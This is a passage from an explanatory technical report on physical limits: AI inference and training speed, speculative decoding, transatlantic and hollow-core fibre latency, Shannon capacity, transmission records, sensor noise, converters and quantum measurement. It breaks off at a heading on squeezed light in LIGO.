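A drawback of this design is that the owner cannot load a different model. A new model requires a new chip, which takes about two months to make, according to the Russian news report *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026). Some adjustment is still possible, as CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) mentions a configurable context length and support for low-rank adapters, which are small additional matrices that modify a model's behaviour.

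HC1 is consistent with the study's conclusion. Its model has about a fiftieth as many weights as Llama 3 405B, and Taalas measured the speed with only about 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. A smaller model and a shorter context are two of the changes the study said would be necessary.

A similar speed on a very large model would be a stronger challenge. *Taalas HC1*, by kaitchup, gives a simulated speed of about 12,000 tokens per second for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 on many Taalas chips. R1 has 61 layers, like DeepSeek-V3, so each layer would have to finish in about 1.4 microseconds, which is less than the study allows for a single exchange between chips.

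The threshold of 10,000 is an engineering limit, because it depends on the assumed delay of 1.5 microseconds per exchange. Even with unlimited memory bandwidth, Llama 3 405B could reach it only if each of the 378 exchanges took at most 265 nanoseconds, which is enough time for light to travel through about 50 metres of fibre.

### The fastest measured speeds

The fastest independent result from late 2026 in the sources here is 3,431 tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B, a 31-billion-parameter model, with a context of 100,000 tokens. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis measured this speed on Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 chips that NVIDIA developed from technology from the chip company Groq. Each chip stores about 500 megabytes in SRAM, the fast memory on the die, and has no DRAM.

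This was about four times the 870 tokens per second of the next-fastest public service, but the test conditions favoured NVIDIA. Artificial Analysis sent requests one at a time to a private system, while the public services were also handling other customers. NVIDIA also showed the same model running at 10,996 tokens per second, which it described as self-reported. If that result is correct, a programmable system can exceed 10,000 tokens per second with a model almost four times the size of the one in HC1.

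At 3,431 tokens per second, each token takes 291 microseconds. The rack's memory can deliver 40 petabytes per second, enough to read the model's 31 gigabytes of weights in less than a microsecond. Even if the model occupied only the 62 or so chips it needs, reading the weights would take about 3 microseconds. Faster memory would therefore speed up this system very little.

Delays between chips would matter much more for a larger model. Four of these racks could hold Llama 3 405B and read it in 2.5 microseconds. Tom's Hardware gives a chip-to-chip delay of 350 nanoseconds, so the 378 exchanges for each token would take 132 microseconds if each needed only one trip between neighbouring chips. Together, the reading and the exchanges would limit the racks to about 7,400 tokens per second. The actual limit would be lower, because the four racks have around a thousand chips and most exchanges would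 take several trips.

| Model and hardware | Tokens per second for one user | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B on Taalas HC1 | 17,000 | Maker's own measurement |
| DeepSeek R1 on many Taalas chips | 12,000 | Simulation |
| Gemma 4 31B on Groq 3 LPX | 10,996 | Maker's own demonstration |
| Gemma 4 31B on Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | Independent, private system |
| Gemma 4 31B on the next-fastest service | 870 | Independent, public service |
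| Llama 3 405B on 128 chips | 743 to 776 | Theoretical model |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras | up to 750 | Supplier's own figure |
| Kimi K2.6 on NVIDIA GB300 | 205 | Independent, public service |

The last two speeds are for much more capable models. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) describes a service that runs OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for a select group of customers on Cerebras chips, each the size of a whole silicon wafer. CoreWeave (2026) reports that its speed of 205 tokens per second on Kimi K2.6, an open model, was the highest among 11 providers that Artificial Analysis tested in May 2026.

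For a fixed model, the largest recent gain in speed came from a new kind of chip, HC1. In August 2024, Cerebras ran Llama 3.1 8B at 1,800 tokens per second, and Willison (2024), in *28th August 2024*, saw 1,833 in its public demonstration. HC1 runs the same model about nine times as fast.

### Guessing several tokens ahead

Speculative decoding lets a large model produce several tokens for each read of its weights. A smaller, faster model predicts the next few tokens. The large model then checks all the predictions in one pass, as it would process several tokens of a prompt. The software keeps the predictions before the first one that fails and replaces that one with a token from the large model.

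The check can preserve the large model's probabilities exactly. The software always accepts a guessed token if the large model gives it at least as high a probability as the small model does. Otherwise, it accepts the token with probability p/q, where p is the large model's probability for the token and q is the small model's. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the small model gave a lower probability than the large model did.

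Suppose the small model gives "cat" and "dog" a probability of 50% each, while the large model gives them 30% and 70%. The software always accepts a guess of "dog", but it accepts a guess of "cat" only 60% of the time and otherwise replaces it with "dog". "Cat" therefore appears in 30% of cases and "dog" in 70% (50% as a guess and 20% as a replacement), which matches the large model.

If each guess has an independent chance a of passing, one check of k guesses produces an average of

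1 + a + a² + … + a^k tokens.

Every pass of the large model yields at least one token of its own. With four guessed tokens per pass, each with an 80% chance of being accepted, the average yield is 3.4 tokens. If each guess takes 5% as long as a pass of the large model, the model generates text about 2.8 times as fast as it would without guessing.

Guessing further ahead soon stops helping, because one rejected guess discards all the guesses after it. If 80% of guesses pass, even an unlimited number of guesses that took no time would give an average of only five tokens per pass. To raise Llama 3 405B from 735 to 10,000 tokens per second, each pass would have to yield 13.6 tokens, which requires at least 93% of guesses to pass.

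Checking guessed tokens adds little time when the arithmetic units would otherwise wait for memory. On a server busy enough to use all its arithmetic capacity, failed guesses take time away from other users. CoreWeave used a form of speculative decoding called EAGLE-3, with four-bit weights, to reach its 205 tokens per second.

### The shortest possible training run

During training, the hardware can process every token of a text in parallel, because the text already contains the correct next token at each position. In each training step, the hardware runs a large batch of text forwards through the layers, works backwards to calculate how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. The layers must run in sequence, and so must the steps, so adding chips cannot shorten training indefinitely.

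Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, turned this into a minimum training time. Their simplified model has two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction, so

training time ≥ steps × layers × 4 × delay per multiplication.

Even the smallest multiplications took about 4.5 microseconds on an A100, the GPU generation before the H100. Doubling this to allow for communication between chips gives 9 microseconds. With 100 layers, each step then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.

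Three months allows 2.2 billion such steps. At 4 million tokens per step, the model can train on 8.8 × 10^15 tokens. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume the common rule of 20 training tokens per weight, so the largest possible model has 440 trillion weights. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token, or about 2 × 10^31 FLOP in total. Under these assumptions, no number of chips could complete a larger run in three months.

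Actual training runs have been much further from this minimum. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe the training of Falcon-180B, a 180-billion-parameter model, on 4,096 A100s. At the chips' peak rate, each step would have taken about 3.5 seconds, roughly a thousand times the 3.6-millisecond minimum.

### Why efficiency falls sooner

Training on H100s with a standard network becomes inefficient at a much smaller scale, about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph count training as inefficient when the chips' utilisation (the share of their peak arithmetic rate that they achieve) falls below 80% of the utilisation a single GPU can sustain.

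Splitting a matrix multiplication among more chips increases the data each chip must exchange per operation. If each chip's share of the work is pictured as a cube, its arithmetic is proportional to the cube's volume and the data it exchanges is proportional to the surface area. Halving every side divides the work among eight times as many chips. Each chip then does an eighth of the arithmetic but exchanges a quarter of the data, which is twice as much data per operation.

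Adding chips still speeds up training when bandwidth is the bottleneck, but each chip contributes less. Once delay is the bottleneck, adding more chips doesn't make training any faster.

In 2024, a training run of 10^28 FLOP would have been about a hundred times the size of the largest run so far. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected the industry to reach that size in about three years, and 10^31 FLOP in about seven, if training runs kept growing 4.2-fold a year.

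Money and electricity may limit training runs before they reach the absolute limit. At 2024 rental prices, a run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars. A three-month run at the absolute limit would need about 3 billion H100s, even if they all ran at their peak rate, and they would draw 2 terawatts, about a tenth of humanity's total energy use.

### What could raise the training limits

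Better networks would help most if they increased bandwidth and reduced delay together. The table gives Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's estimates of the largest efficient three-month run on H100s, for models that use all their weights for every token. NVLink normally connects only the GPUs within one server.

| Network and chip delays | Largest efficient run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Standard network | 2 × 10^28 |
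| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10^29 |
| NVLink speed between all GPUs | 4 × 10^29 |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10^31 |

Larger batches could have an even greater effect because they reduce the number of steps. The absolute limit on the size of a run is proportional to the square of the batch size and inversely proportional to the square of the number of layers. Doubling the batch size while keeping the number of layers and the delay fixed would therefore allow a run four times as large.

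But a larger batch is useful only up to a point. Each step uses a sample of text to estimate how the weights should change, and a larger sample makes this estimate less noisy. In a formula that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cite, a batch of b tokens achieves a fraction

1/(1 + B/b)

of the best possible improvement per step, where B measures the noise. A batch of B tokens achieves half of the maximum. Making it ten times larger raises this to 91%, or only 1.8 times the progress for ten times the computation.

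The useful batch size, B, grows as the model improves, because the remaining errors are harder to detect in a small sample. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that B grows with the sixth root of training computation, so a run 1,000 times as large can use batches about three times as large. Researchers at DeepSeek reported growth closer to the cube root, which would allow batches about ten times as large for the same run. That would raise the limit for efficient training from 2 × 10^28 to about 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this optimistic, partly because DeepSeek trained many of its models on more than the recommended 20 tokens per weight.

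Uncertainty about batch size therefore changes the result by five orders of magnitude, far more than a tenfold reduction in delay does. The estimate also depends on how many layers large models need, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found few good studies of this. Their simulation is also optimistic in assuming that GPUs never fail.

Splitting a training run among distant sites need not add much delay. If each site has a complete copy of the model and processes part of the batch, the sites need to combine their results only once per step. Light takes 5 milliseconds to travel each way through 1,000 kilometres of fibre, a small fraction of a step that lasts several seconds. If the sites instead divided each layer between them and had to exchange data 400 times per step, those exchanges would take at least 2 seconds. Even with complete copies, the sites would need enough bandwidth to send updates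 for all the weights.

These limits apply to training on existing text. When a model learns from its own answers, training also has to wait for the model to generate them. At 205 tokens per second, a 100,000-token answer takes about eight minutes, however many other answers the hardware generates in parallel.

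## Sending signals over distance

Whether delay or data rate matters more depends on the length of the message. Sending a terabyte from New York to London at one terabit per second takes 8 seconds, plus about 27 milliseconds for the trip. For a message of a few thousand bits, the trip accounts for nearly all of the time.

### New York to London

The shortest path between the two cities over the Earth's surface is about 5,570 kilometres. Light in a vacuum would cover it in 18.6 milliseconds. In ordinary glass fibre, light travels at about two thirds of that speed and would take 27.3 milliseconds. Network operators usually quote the round trip, which would take at least 37.2 milliseconds in a vacuum and 54.6 milliseconds in fibre.

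The operator of the fastest transatlantic cable, now called EXA Express, measured a round trip of just under 58.95 milliseconds between two data centres, according to Converge Digest. JSA's *Ahead of the Pack* places the data centres in Slough, west of London, and Secaucus, New Jersey. The round trip took 59% longer than light would need in a vacuum, but only 8% longer than it would need in a perfectly direct glass fibre.

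The measured delay corresponds to about 6,000 kilometres of fibre. Converge Digest puts the undersea part at 44.92 milliseconds, which leaves 14 milliseconds for equipment and land routes. The cable is fast because it takes a short path across the Atlantic that earlier builders had considered too risky, according to The Broadcast Bridge's *Trans-Atlantic Network Latency Reduced*. A straighter route could now cut the delay by at most a few milliseconds, so any large improvement requires replacing the glass.

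### Hollow-core fibre

A hollow-core fibre carries light through air or another gas, where it travels almost as fast as in a vacuum. Thin glass membranes around the core keep the light inside by reflecting it, except at wavelengths that resonate within the membranes and leak through. The thickness of the membranes therefore determines which wavelengths the fibre can carry.

*Broadband optical fibre with an attenuation lower than 0.1 decibel per kilometre* (Petrovich, Numkam Fokoua and colleagues, 2025) reported the first hollow-core fibre to lose less light than the best glass fibre. Its core is about 29 micrometres wide and is surrounded by nested tubes with walls about half a micrometre thick. The fibre lost 0.091 decibels per kilometre, compared with about 0.14 for the best glass. Every 10 decibels of loss reduces the light to a tenth, so after 100 kilometres 12% of the light would remain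 in the hollow fibre and 4% in the glass.

Such small losses are hard to measure. On an earlier fibre only 4 kilometres long, three methods gave results between 0.055 and 0.11 decibels per kilometre, so Petrovich and colleagues made a 15-kilometre fibre to get a reliable number. *Design of Angular-offset Interstitial-Tube-Assisted Hollow-Core Fibers with Ultrahigh Mode Purity* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a later, lower figure of 0.052 over 40 kilometres, and the manufacturer FiberHome (2026) claims 0.05 for its own product. Petrovich and colleagues' model predicts that a wider core could reduce the loss to 0.018, but the fibre would be stiffer and would lose light in bends tighter than 16 centimetres in radius.

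China Telecom and its partners tested hollow-core fibre over 1,007 kilometres in 2026. The signal took 3.43 milliseconds one way, according to Mediasat's *China Sets Distance Record for Hollow-Core Fiber Transmission* (2026). Light in a vacuum would have taken 3.36 milliseconds, so a faster signal could cut the delay on that route by at most 2%. At the same speed, a signal in a hollow-core cable along the EXA Express route would make the round trip in about 41 milliseconds.

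Commercial use has begun on shorter routes. Microsoft had about 1,200 kilometres of hollow-core fibre carrying live traffic in 2025 and had announced plans for 15,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft-backed research team builds hollow-core cable with lowest signal loss recorded*. Global Times' *China completes world's 1st 1,000-km bidirectional transmission test with hollow-core fiber* mentions a Shenzhen–Hong Kong line for financial traffic and more than ten other commercial and pilot projects.

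Laboratory results suggest that hollow-core fibre could carry signals across an ocean. In *1-Tb/s/λ Transmission over Record 10714-km AR-HCF*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) sent one terabit per second on a single wavelength around a 147-kilometre loop 73 times. One remaining problem is that carbon dioxide and water vapour trapped in the core absorb narrow bands of wavelengths. Absorption that is negligible over a few kilometres can remove more than nine tenths of a band's light over hundreds of kilometres.

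### Microwave and satellite links

Radio waves in air also travel at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, and a chain of microwave towers can follow a straighter line than a buried cable. Each tower has to be visible from the next, and because the Earth is curved, two towers a distance d apart on flat ground need a height of about d²/8R, where R is the Earth's radius. Ignoring the slight bending of radio waves in air, that is 49 metres for towers 50 kilometres apart and 196 metres at 100 kilometres. *cISP* (2018) proposed a network of such towers for the small share of internet traffic that needs the lowest delay. Towers carry far less data than fibre, and they cannot cross an ocean.

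A signal from New York can reach London sooner through low-orbit satellites than through a direct glass fibre. If it went straight up to satellites at an altitude of 550 kilometres, passed between them by laser and came straight down, it would travel about 7,150 kilometres. This would take 24 milliseconds one way if the satellites added no delay and lay along the shortest path. A geostationary satellite, which stays above one point on the equator at an altitude of 35,786 kilometres, is too far away to deliver the signal as soon as fibre would.

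| New York to London and back | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Light in a vacuum, shortest path | 37.2 |
| Hollow-core fibre along the EXA Express route | 41 |
| Satellites at 550 kilometres | 48 |
| Glass fibre, shortest path | 54.6 |
| EXA Express, measured | 58.95 |
| Geostationary satellite | at least 477 |

Entangled particles cannot carry a signal faster than light, because each side's measurement results look random whatever the other side does. The two sides can see the correlation only by comparing results over an ordinary link.

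### Delay on the ordinary internet

Most internet traffic is much slower than the best cable allows. In *Towards a Speed of Light Internet*, Singla, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2015) found that delays were typically more than 10 times the minimum set by the speed of light, and often more than 100 times. They attributed this to both the physical network and the protocols, the rules computers follow to exchange data.

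Protocols multiply network delay because they need several round trips. To load a secure web page, a browser typically uses one round trip to open the connection, at least one to agree on encryption and another to request the page. Over EXA Express, three round trips take 177 milliseconds, almost five times as long as one round trip at the speed of light.

*cISP* estimates that cutting each round trip to the light-speed minimum could make the internet up to three or four times as fast without changing protocols. Light's slower speed in glass accounts for a factor of about 1.5, so indirect routes and other network delays would account for the remaining factor of 2 to 2.7. A page that took 30 times the minimum to load would still take at least 7.5 times the minimum on such a network, because of its protocols and servers. These measurements are old, and some newer protocols need fewer round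 trips, so the split may be different now.

### Nerve fibres

The fastest human nerve fibres carry signals at up to about 120 metres per second. Light in glass travels 1.7 million times as fast, and even signals in the slow wires on a chip, sent through repeaters, travel 50,000 to 120,000 times as fast.

A nerve impulse is slow because the fibre has to regenerate it along the way. Charged atoms flow through the fibre's membrane and change its voltage, which triggers the next stretch. In the fastest fibres, a fatty insulating layer lets the impulse skip from one gap in the insulation to the next, much as a repeater drives a whole segment of wire. Fibres without this layer conduct at around one metre per second.

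At 120 metres per second, a signal in the fastest nerve fibres takes 1.25 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres, roughly the width of a brain. Light in glass travels about 250 kilometres in that time. Two computers that far apart could exchange signals as quickly as two sides of a brain joined by such fibres, not counting the delay of the computers' own circuits.

### Shannon's limit on data rate

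In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, showed that a noisy link has a maximum rate for reliable messages, its channel capacity:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N).

Here B is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies the signal occupies, and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power.

A rough argument explains the formula. A signal of bandwidth B can carry 2B independent values per second. The received values are about √(S + N) in size, and noise blurs each one by about √N, so the receiver can distinguish roughly √(1 + S/N) levels. Each value therefore carries ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits, and multiplying by 2B gives the capacity.

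A radio channel 20 megahertz wide, with a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise, has a capacity of 20 million × log₂(1,001), or 199 megabits per second. Doubling the power raises the capacity by only 10%, to 219 megabits per second. Doubling the bandwidth at the original power raises it to 359, even though the wider channel lets in twice as much noise.

### How close error-correcting codes come

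Shannon proved that errors can be made as rare as the designer likes at any rate below capacity, but his proof doesn't provide a practical method. The simplest method is repetition. If a link flips 1% of bits at random, sending every bit three times and taking a majority vote reduces errors to about 0.03%, but it also cuts the useful data rate to a third. The link's capacity is 0.92 useful bits per transmitted bit, so a better code could carry nearly three times as much data as repetition, with far fewer errors.

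Modern error-correcting codes approach capacity by protecting data in long blocks. Each check bit depends on many data bits, and the receiver searches for the message that best fits all the checks. Longer blocks work better because the fraction of bits that noise flips varies less from block to block, but the receiver has to wait for a whole block and do more computation.

In *423.7 + 426.5 Tb/s GMI Bi-Directional HCF Transmission*, Yang, Aparecido and colleagues (2026) sent data both ways through 60 kilometres of hollow-core fibre. They calculated that an ideal code would deliver 423.7 terabits per second in one direction and 426.5 in the other. With real codes they recovered 396.9 and 399.9, or 94% of the ideal, so better codes alone could add only about 7% to the data rate. The ideal figures assume the way they shaped the light signal, so the gap to Shannon's capacity is somewhat larger.

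### Why more light can carry less data

Too much signal power does harm in glass fibre, whereas in most links more power always helps a little. Intense light slightly changes the speed of light in the glass, so each wavelength disturbs the others, which adds noise at the receiver.

Saber and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Silica Assumptions*, explain that this interference grows with roughly the cube of the power P in each channel, while the noise from the amplifiers along the route stays about constant. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

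P/(N + kP³),

where N is the amplifier noise and k depends on the fibre. The ratio is highest when kP³ equals N/2. If an operator then doubles the power, the interference grows eightfold and the ratio falls by 40%. A channel with a ratio of 100 at its best power can carry 6.7 bits per second for each hertz of bandwidth, but only 5.9 at twice that power.

For a typical channel 50 gigahertz wide, the best power is only 1 to 1.6 milliwatts. The limit applies to receivers that treat the interference as random. The signals themselves determine much of the interference, so a receiver that knew all of them could in principle calculate and remove part of it, but this would take a lot of computation.

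Hollow-core fibre largely avoids the problem because almost none of the light touches glass. Saber and Jiang put the effect at about 2,600 times weaker, and experimenters have launched one to nearly three watts into such fibres. Other limits then apply, including the amplifiers' power use and damage where the hollow fibre joins ordinary glass.

### Transmission records

The record data rate for ordinary single-core fibre is 450 terabits per second. An international team achieved it over 39 kilometres of fibre already installed under London, according to *World Record* (2026) from NICT, Japan's national communications laboratory. The figure assumes an ideal error-correcting code, so the usable rate would be a little lower.

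The gain came from bandwidth, since the London test used 42.4 terahertz and commercial systems use up to about 10. The test carried 10.6 bits per second for each hertz, and at that density 10 terahertz would carry about 106 terabits per second. This agrees with the limit of roughly 100 terabits per second that a Chinese engineer gives for standard fibre in the usual wavelength bands, in Mediasat's *Chinese engineers push fiber to 3.2 Pbps on commercial hardware* (2026).

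The London signal already filled most of the range in which glass is transparent enough, so little unused bandwidth remains. Raising the signal-to-noise ratio a thousandfold would only about triple the rate, even counting both polarizations of the light. Engineers therefore put several cores in one fibre. A Chinese team reached 3,200 terabits per second with 24 cores, more than the 2,259 terabits per second that the research firm TeleGeography gives for all international internet bandwidth in 2026. Each core carried an average of 133 terabits per second, less than a third of the single-core record.

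Distance lowers the data rate because every amplifier adds noise. GlobeNewswire's *Researchers send 100 Tb/s of data over 2,000 km* (2026) reports a Japanese test by NTT at just over 100 terabits per second. NICT's *World Record Achieved in Transmission Capacity and Distance* (2025) describes a test at ten times that rate over a similar distance, using a standard-width fibre with 19 cores.

| Fibre | Distance (km) | Terabits per second | Type of result |
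|---|---|---|---|
| One glass core, installed in London | 39 | 450 | Assumes an ideal code |
| Hollow core (Yang and colleagues) | 60 | 397 + 400 | Decoded after the test |
| Hollow core (China Telecom) | 1,007 | 64 + 64 | Real time |
| Single fibre (NTT) | 2,000 | over 100 | Laboratory test |
| 19 glass cores (NICT) | 1,808 | 1,020 | After error correction |
| 24 glass cores (Chinese team) | 10.3 | 3,200 | Real time |

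*Record-Breaking 1935.6 bit/s/Hz Spectral Efficiency in 19-Ring-Core Fiber Transmission* (2025) estimates a much higher rate of 25,240 terabits per second, again assuming an ideal code. Each of the fiber's ring-shaped cores carries several patterns of light at once, and each pattern is a separate channel.

### The least energy a received bit needs

Shannon's formula also gives a minimum energy per bit. A receiver at temperature T picks up thermal noise with a power of k_B T for each hertz of bandwidth, so a signal of power P has a capacity of

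B log₂(1 + P/(k_B T B)).

Spreading the same received power P over more bandwidth raises the capacity, but only towards a ceiling of P/(k_B T ln 2). Each bit must therefore arrive with at least k_B T ln 2 of energy, or 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. This equals the Landauer limit, but the receiver does not have to give the energy off as heat. Receiving a billion bits per second would need at least 2.9 picowatts.

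A colder receiver needs less, but quantum mechanics prevents the minimum from falling to zero. The physicist John Pendry showed in 1983 that a single channel carrying R bits per second needs a power of at least

P = 3ħ(ln 2)²R²/π.

At 10^9 bits per second, this is about 5 × 10^-17 watts, roughly 1/60,000 of the thermal minimum at room temperature. To approach it, a link would have to use radio waves of a few hundred megahertz in surroundings colder than about 0.01 kelvin.

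The power grows with the square of the rate because a faster signal needs both more photons per second and higher frequencies, and a photon's energy is proportional to its frequency. Splitting the signal across ten parallel channels, each at a tenth of the rate, would reduce the total power to a tenth.

#### A laser link from deep space

A practical link must transmit far more energy than its receiver collects, because the beam spreads as it travels. Suppose a spacecraft 300 million kilometres away, twice the distance from the Earth to the Sun, sends 4 watts of infrared laser light through a telescope 22 centimetres wide. Diffraction would make the beam about 2,000 kilometres wide when it reached Earth. A 5-metre telescope there would collect about 3.5 of every trillion photons, or 1.4 × 10^-11 watts, even if the air and the optics absorbed nothing.

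This is about 100 million photons per second. At one bit per photon, the link would carry 100 megabits per second, and each bit would use 45 times the thermal minimum energy at room temperature. Pendry's bound on the minimum power for this rate is about 30 million times lower than the received power. The spacecraft cannot get closer to the bound by switching to low-energy radio photons, because its beam would spread too far. At a wavelength of one centimetre, the received power with the same two telescopes would be about 40 million times lower.

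However, the link can send more than one bit per photon. If the laser fires one pulse in any of 1,024 time slots, the choice of slot conveys ten bits, so a single detected photon can deliver all ten. Sending data this way takes longer because most slots stay empty, and the receiver has to detect single photons without mistaking stray light for a pulse.

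## How quickly and finely a sensor can measure

Light and charge vary randomly, so a sensor has to collect enough signal for a real difference to stand out. The time this takes limits the sensor's speed. Every camera has to wait for photons, as does a telescope receiving a faint laser link.

### Shot noise and exposure time

Photons arrive at random moments, so if a pixel detects an average of N photons per exposure, the count typically varies by √N from one exposure to the next. This variation, called shot noise, gives a signal-to-noise ratio of N/√N, or √N. A ratio of 40, at which the image of an evenly lit grey wall varies by 2.5% from pixel to pixel, requires 1,600 detected photons. A ratio of 80 requires four times as many, and so an exposure four times as long.

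The exposure depends on the light. Suppose E lux (the standard unit of illumination) falls on a surface that reflects a fraction ρ of it. A lens whose focal length is F times the diameter of its aperture delivers ρE/4F² lux to the sensor. In green light, one lux brings about 4,100 photons per second to each square micrometre. A pixel with an area of A square micrometres that detects a fraction q of these photons needs an exposure of

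t = 4F²N/(4,100 qAρE) seconds.

A camera with an f/2 lens and pixels 3 micrometres wide that detect 80% of the photons that reach them takes about 4.3/E seconds to collect 1,600 photons per pixel from a surface that reflects 20% of the light, where E is the illuminance on the surface in lux.

| Scene | Illumination (lux) | Exposure for a ratio of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sunlight | 100,000 | 0.04 ms |
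| Overcast day | 10,000 | 0.4 ms |
| Office | 500 | 9 ms |
| Street lighting | 10 | 430 ms |

A perfect sensor would shorten these exposures by only a fifth, because this one already detects 80% of the photons. A wider aperture saves more time, since halving F cuts the exposure to a quarter. Averaging each block of four pixels also cuts the exposure to a quarter, but it halves the resolution in each direction.

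### Noise in the electronics

The sensor's own electronics add to the shot noise. If S photons each free one electron, the signal-to-noise ratio is

S/√(S + Dt + σ²),

where D is the dark current (the rate at which heat frees electrons without any light) and σ is the read noise (the random error in measuring the charge). *Visible-Light High-Contrast Imaging and Polarimetry with SCExAO/VAMPIRES* (2024) uses the same three noise terms for a photon-counting camera. With 1,600 photons, a read noise of 10 electrons lowers the ratio only from 40 to 39. With four photons, it lowers the ratio from 2 to 0.4.

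Much of the read noise is thermal. The random motion of electrons in a resistance R produces a noise voltage of √(4k_B T RΔf), where Δf is the bandwidth of the circuit. Slower readout needs less bandwidth, so it produces less of this noise. *The ORCA-TWIN qCMOS Experiment I* (2025) notes that read noise depends on the square root of the bandwidth. Heat also leaves a random charge of √(k_B T C) on a capacitor C each time the circuit resets it.

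*Single-Photon Counting CMOS Detectors for the Habitable Worlds Observatory* (Alexani, Gallagher and Figer, 2026) reports tests of a 9.4-megapixel sensor for a planned NASA space telescope. According to the sensor's maker, one electron changes the voltage on a pixel's readout capacitor by 170 microvolts. This implies a capacitance of 0.94 femtofarads, so each reset leaves a random charge of about 12 electrons at room temperature. The sensor removes this error by measuring the voltage once after the reset and again after the signal arrives, then subtracting. Alexani and colleagues measured a remaining read noise of 0.19 electrons.

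At that level, the sensor can count individual photons. The number of electrons is always whole, so noise causes a miscount only if it shifts the reading by more than half an electron. Alexani and colleagues give an error rate of about 5% for a read noise of 0.3 electrons, 0.6% for 0.2 and 0.04% for 0.15.

Such low noise requires slow readout. The noise is 0.19 electrons at 2.5 frames per second, and the maker lists 0.25 electrons at 5 frames per second. That is an increase by a factor of 1.3, close to the 1.4 that the square-root rule predicts for doubling the frame rate, although the two tests may have differed in other ways.

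At its most sensitive wavelength, 485 nanometres, the sensor detects 88% of photons. Perfect detection would raise the signal-to-noise ratio at that wavelength by only 7% in good light. Other imperfections can have a larger effect. *Machine vision with small numbers of detected photons per inference* (2026) describes a camera of the same type with a quantum efficiency (the share of photons that free an electron) of 86%, but an effective detection efficiency of about 68%. The largest remaining gains for visible light would come from reading such sensors faster without adding noise.

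### Turning the signal into bits

An analogue-to-digital converter measures a voltage at regular intervals and rounds each result to one of 2^n levels. For a sine wave that fills the converter's range, rounding alone limits the signal-to-noise ratio to

6.02n + 1.76 decibels.

The converter also measures slightly too early or too late, an error known as timing jitter. A fast signal changes more in that time, so the same jitter causes a larger error. For a sine wave of frequency f and a typical timing error σ_t, the ratio is at most

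−20 log₁₀(2πfσ_t) decibels.

Timing jitter of 0.1 picoseconds limits the signal-to-noise ratio to 64 decibels (about 10 bits) for a one-gigahertz signal and 44 decibels (about 7 bits) for a ten-gigahertz signal, no matter how many quantization levels the converter has.

Thermal noise sets a minimum energy for each measurement. The converter stores the voltage on a capacitor C, where the noise power is k_B T/C. A sine wave with a full range of V has a signal power of V²/8, and charging the capacitor through that range takes an energy of CV². Combining these gives

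energy per measurement ≈ 8k_B T × SNR,

where SNR is the ratio of signal power to noise power. A 12-bit measurement at room temperature needs about 0.8 picojoules, and each additional bit quadruples the energy.

Engineers track progress with Boris Murmann's survey of published converters. Above a precision of about 50 decibels, most of the leading designs follow the thermal rule that one more bit takes four times the energy. Better circuits can bring them closer to the minimum energy but cannot change the rule. At lower precision, transistors and wiring affect the energy more, so better manufacturing still reduces it.

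Verreault (2024), in *Oversampling ADC*, found that most of the survey's designs above 80 decibels measure far more often than the signal requires and average the results, which increases precision but reduces speed. According to Microwave Journal's *RF data converter performance and evaluation methods*, efficiency worsens sharply above about 100 megahertz. The thermal minimum per measurement does not rise with speed, so fast converters have the most room for improvement.

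### Diffraction

A longer exposure cannot make an image sharper than the lens allows. Light spreads out as it passes through an aperture, so a lens of diameter D can separate two points only if the angle between them is at least about

θ = 1.22λ/D radians,

where λ is the wavelength. A camera lens with an aperture of 3 millimetres can separate points 2.2 centimetres apart at a distance of 100 metres in green light. A car radar with a wavelength of 3.9 millimetres and an antenna 10 centimetres wide needs them to be 4.8 metres apart.

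On the camera's sensor, the blur has a radius of 1.22λF, or 1.3 micrometres at f/2. Pixels much smaller than this would add little detail, and each would collect fewer photons.

Diffraction blurs a single isolated point into a spot, but a camera can locate the spot's centre to within roughly the spot's width divided by √N, where N is the number of photons detected. With 1,600 photons, the error is about a fortieth of the width.

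### Independent and entangled photons

An interferometer splits light between two paths and recombines it. The output brightness depends on the phase difference between the two beams, which changes with the difference in path length. Shot noise limits a phase measurement with N independent photons to a precision of about 1/√N radians.

Entangled photons share a single quantum state, which lets them measure phase more precisely than independent photons can. In one such state, all N photons take one path in superposition with all N taking the other. The phase then affects the state N times as strongly as it would affect a single photon, and the error falls to about 1/N, the Heisenberg limit. For 1,600 photons, the error would fall from 1/40 to 1/1,600 of a radian.

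This state is fragile because a single lost photon can reveal which path the whole group took. If 5% of photons are lost, a group of 20 arrives complete 36% of the time, and a group of 1,600 arrives complete with a probability of about 2 × 10^-36.

Other entangled states tolerate loss better, but they cannot restore the full advantage. Demkowicz-Dobrzański, Kołodyński and Guță (2012), in *The elusive Heisenberg limit in quantum enhanced metrology*, showed that if a fraction η of the photons gets through, the error is at least

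√((1 − η)/ηN).

With N independent photons, of which a fraction η survives, the error is 1/√(ηN). Entanglement can reduce this error by at most a factor of 1/√(1 − η), however many photons there are. At 5% loss, that factor is 4.5. According to *General framework for estimating the ultimate precision limit in noisy quantum-enhanced metrology* (2012), the error with entangled photons falls as 1/N only while N is well below η/(1 − η), which is 19 photons at 5% loss.

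The review *100±Δt Years of Quantum Uncertainty* (2026) reports that quantum error correction can restore the 1/N rule, but only for certain combinations of signal and noise.

### Squeezed light in LIGO

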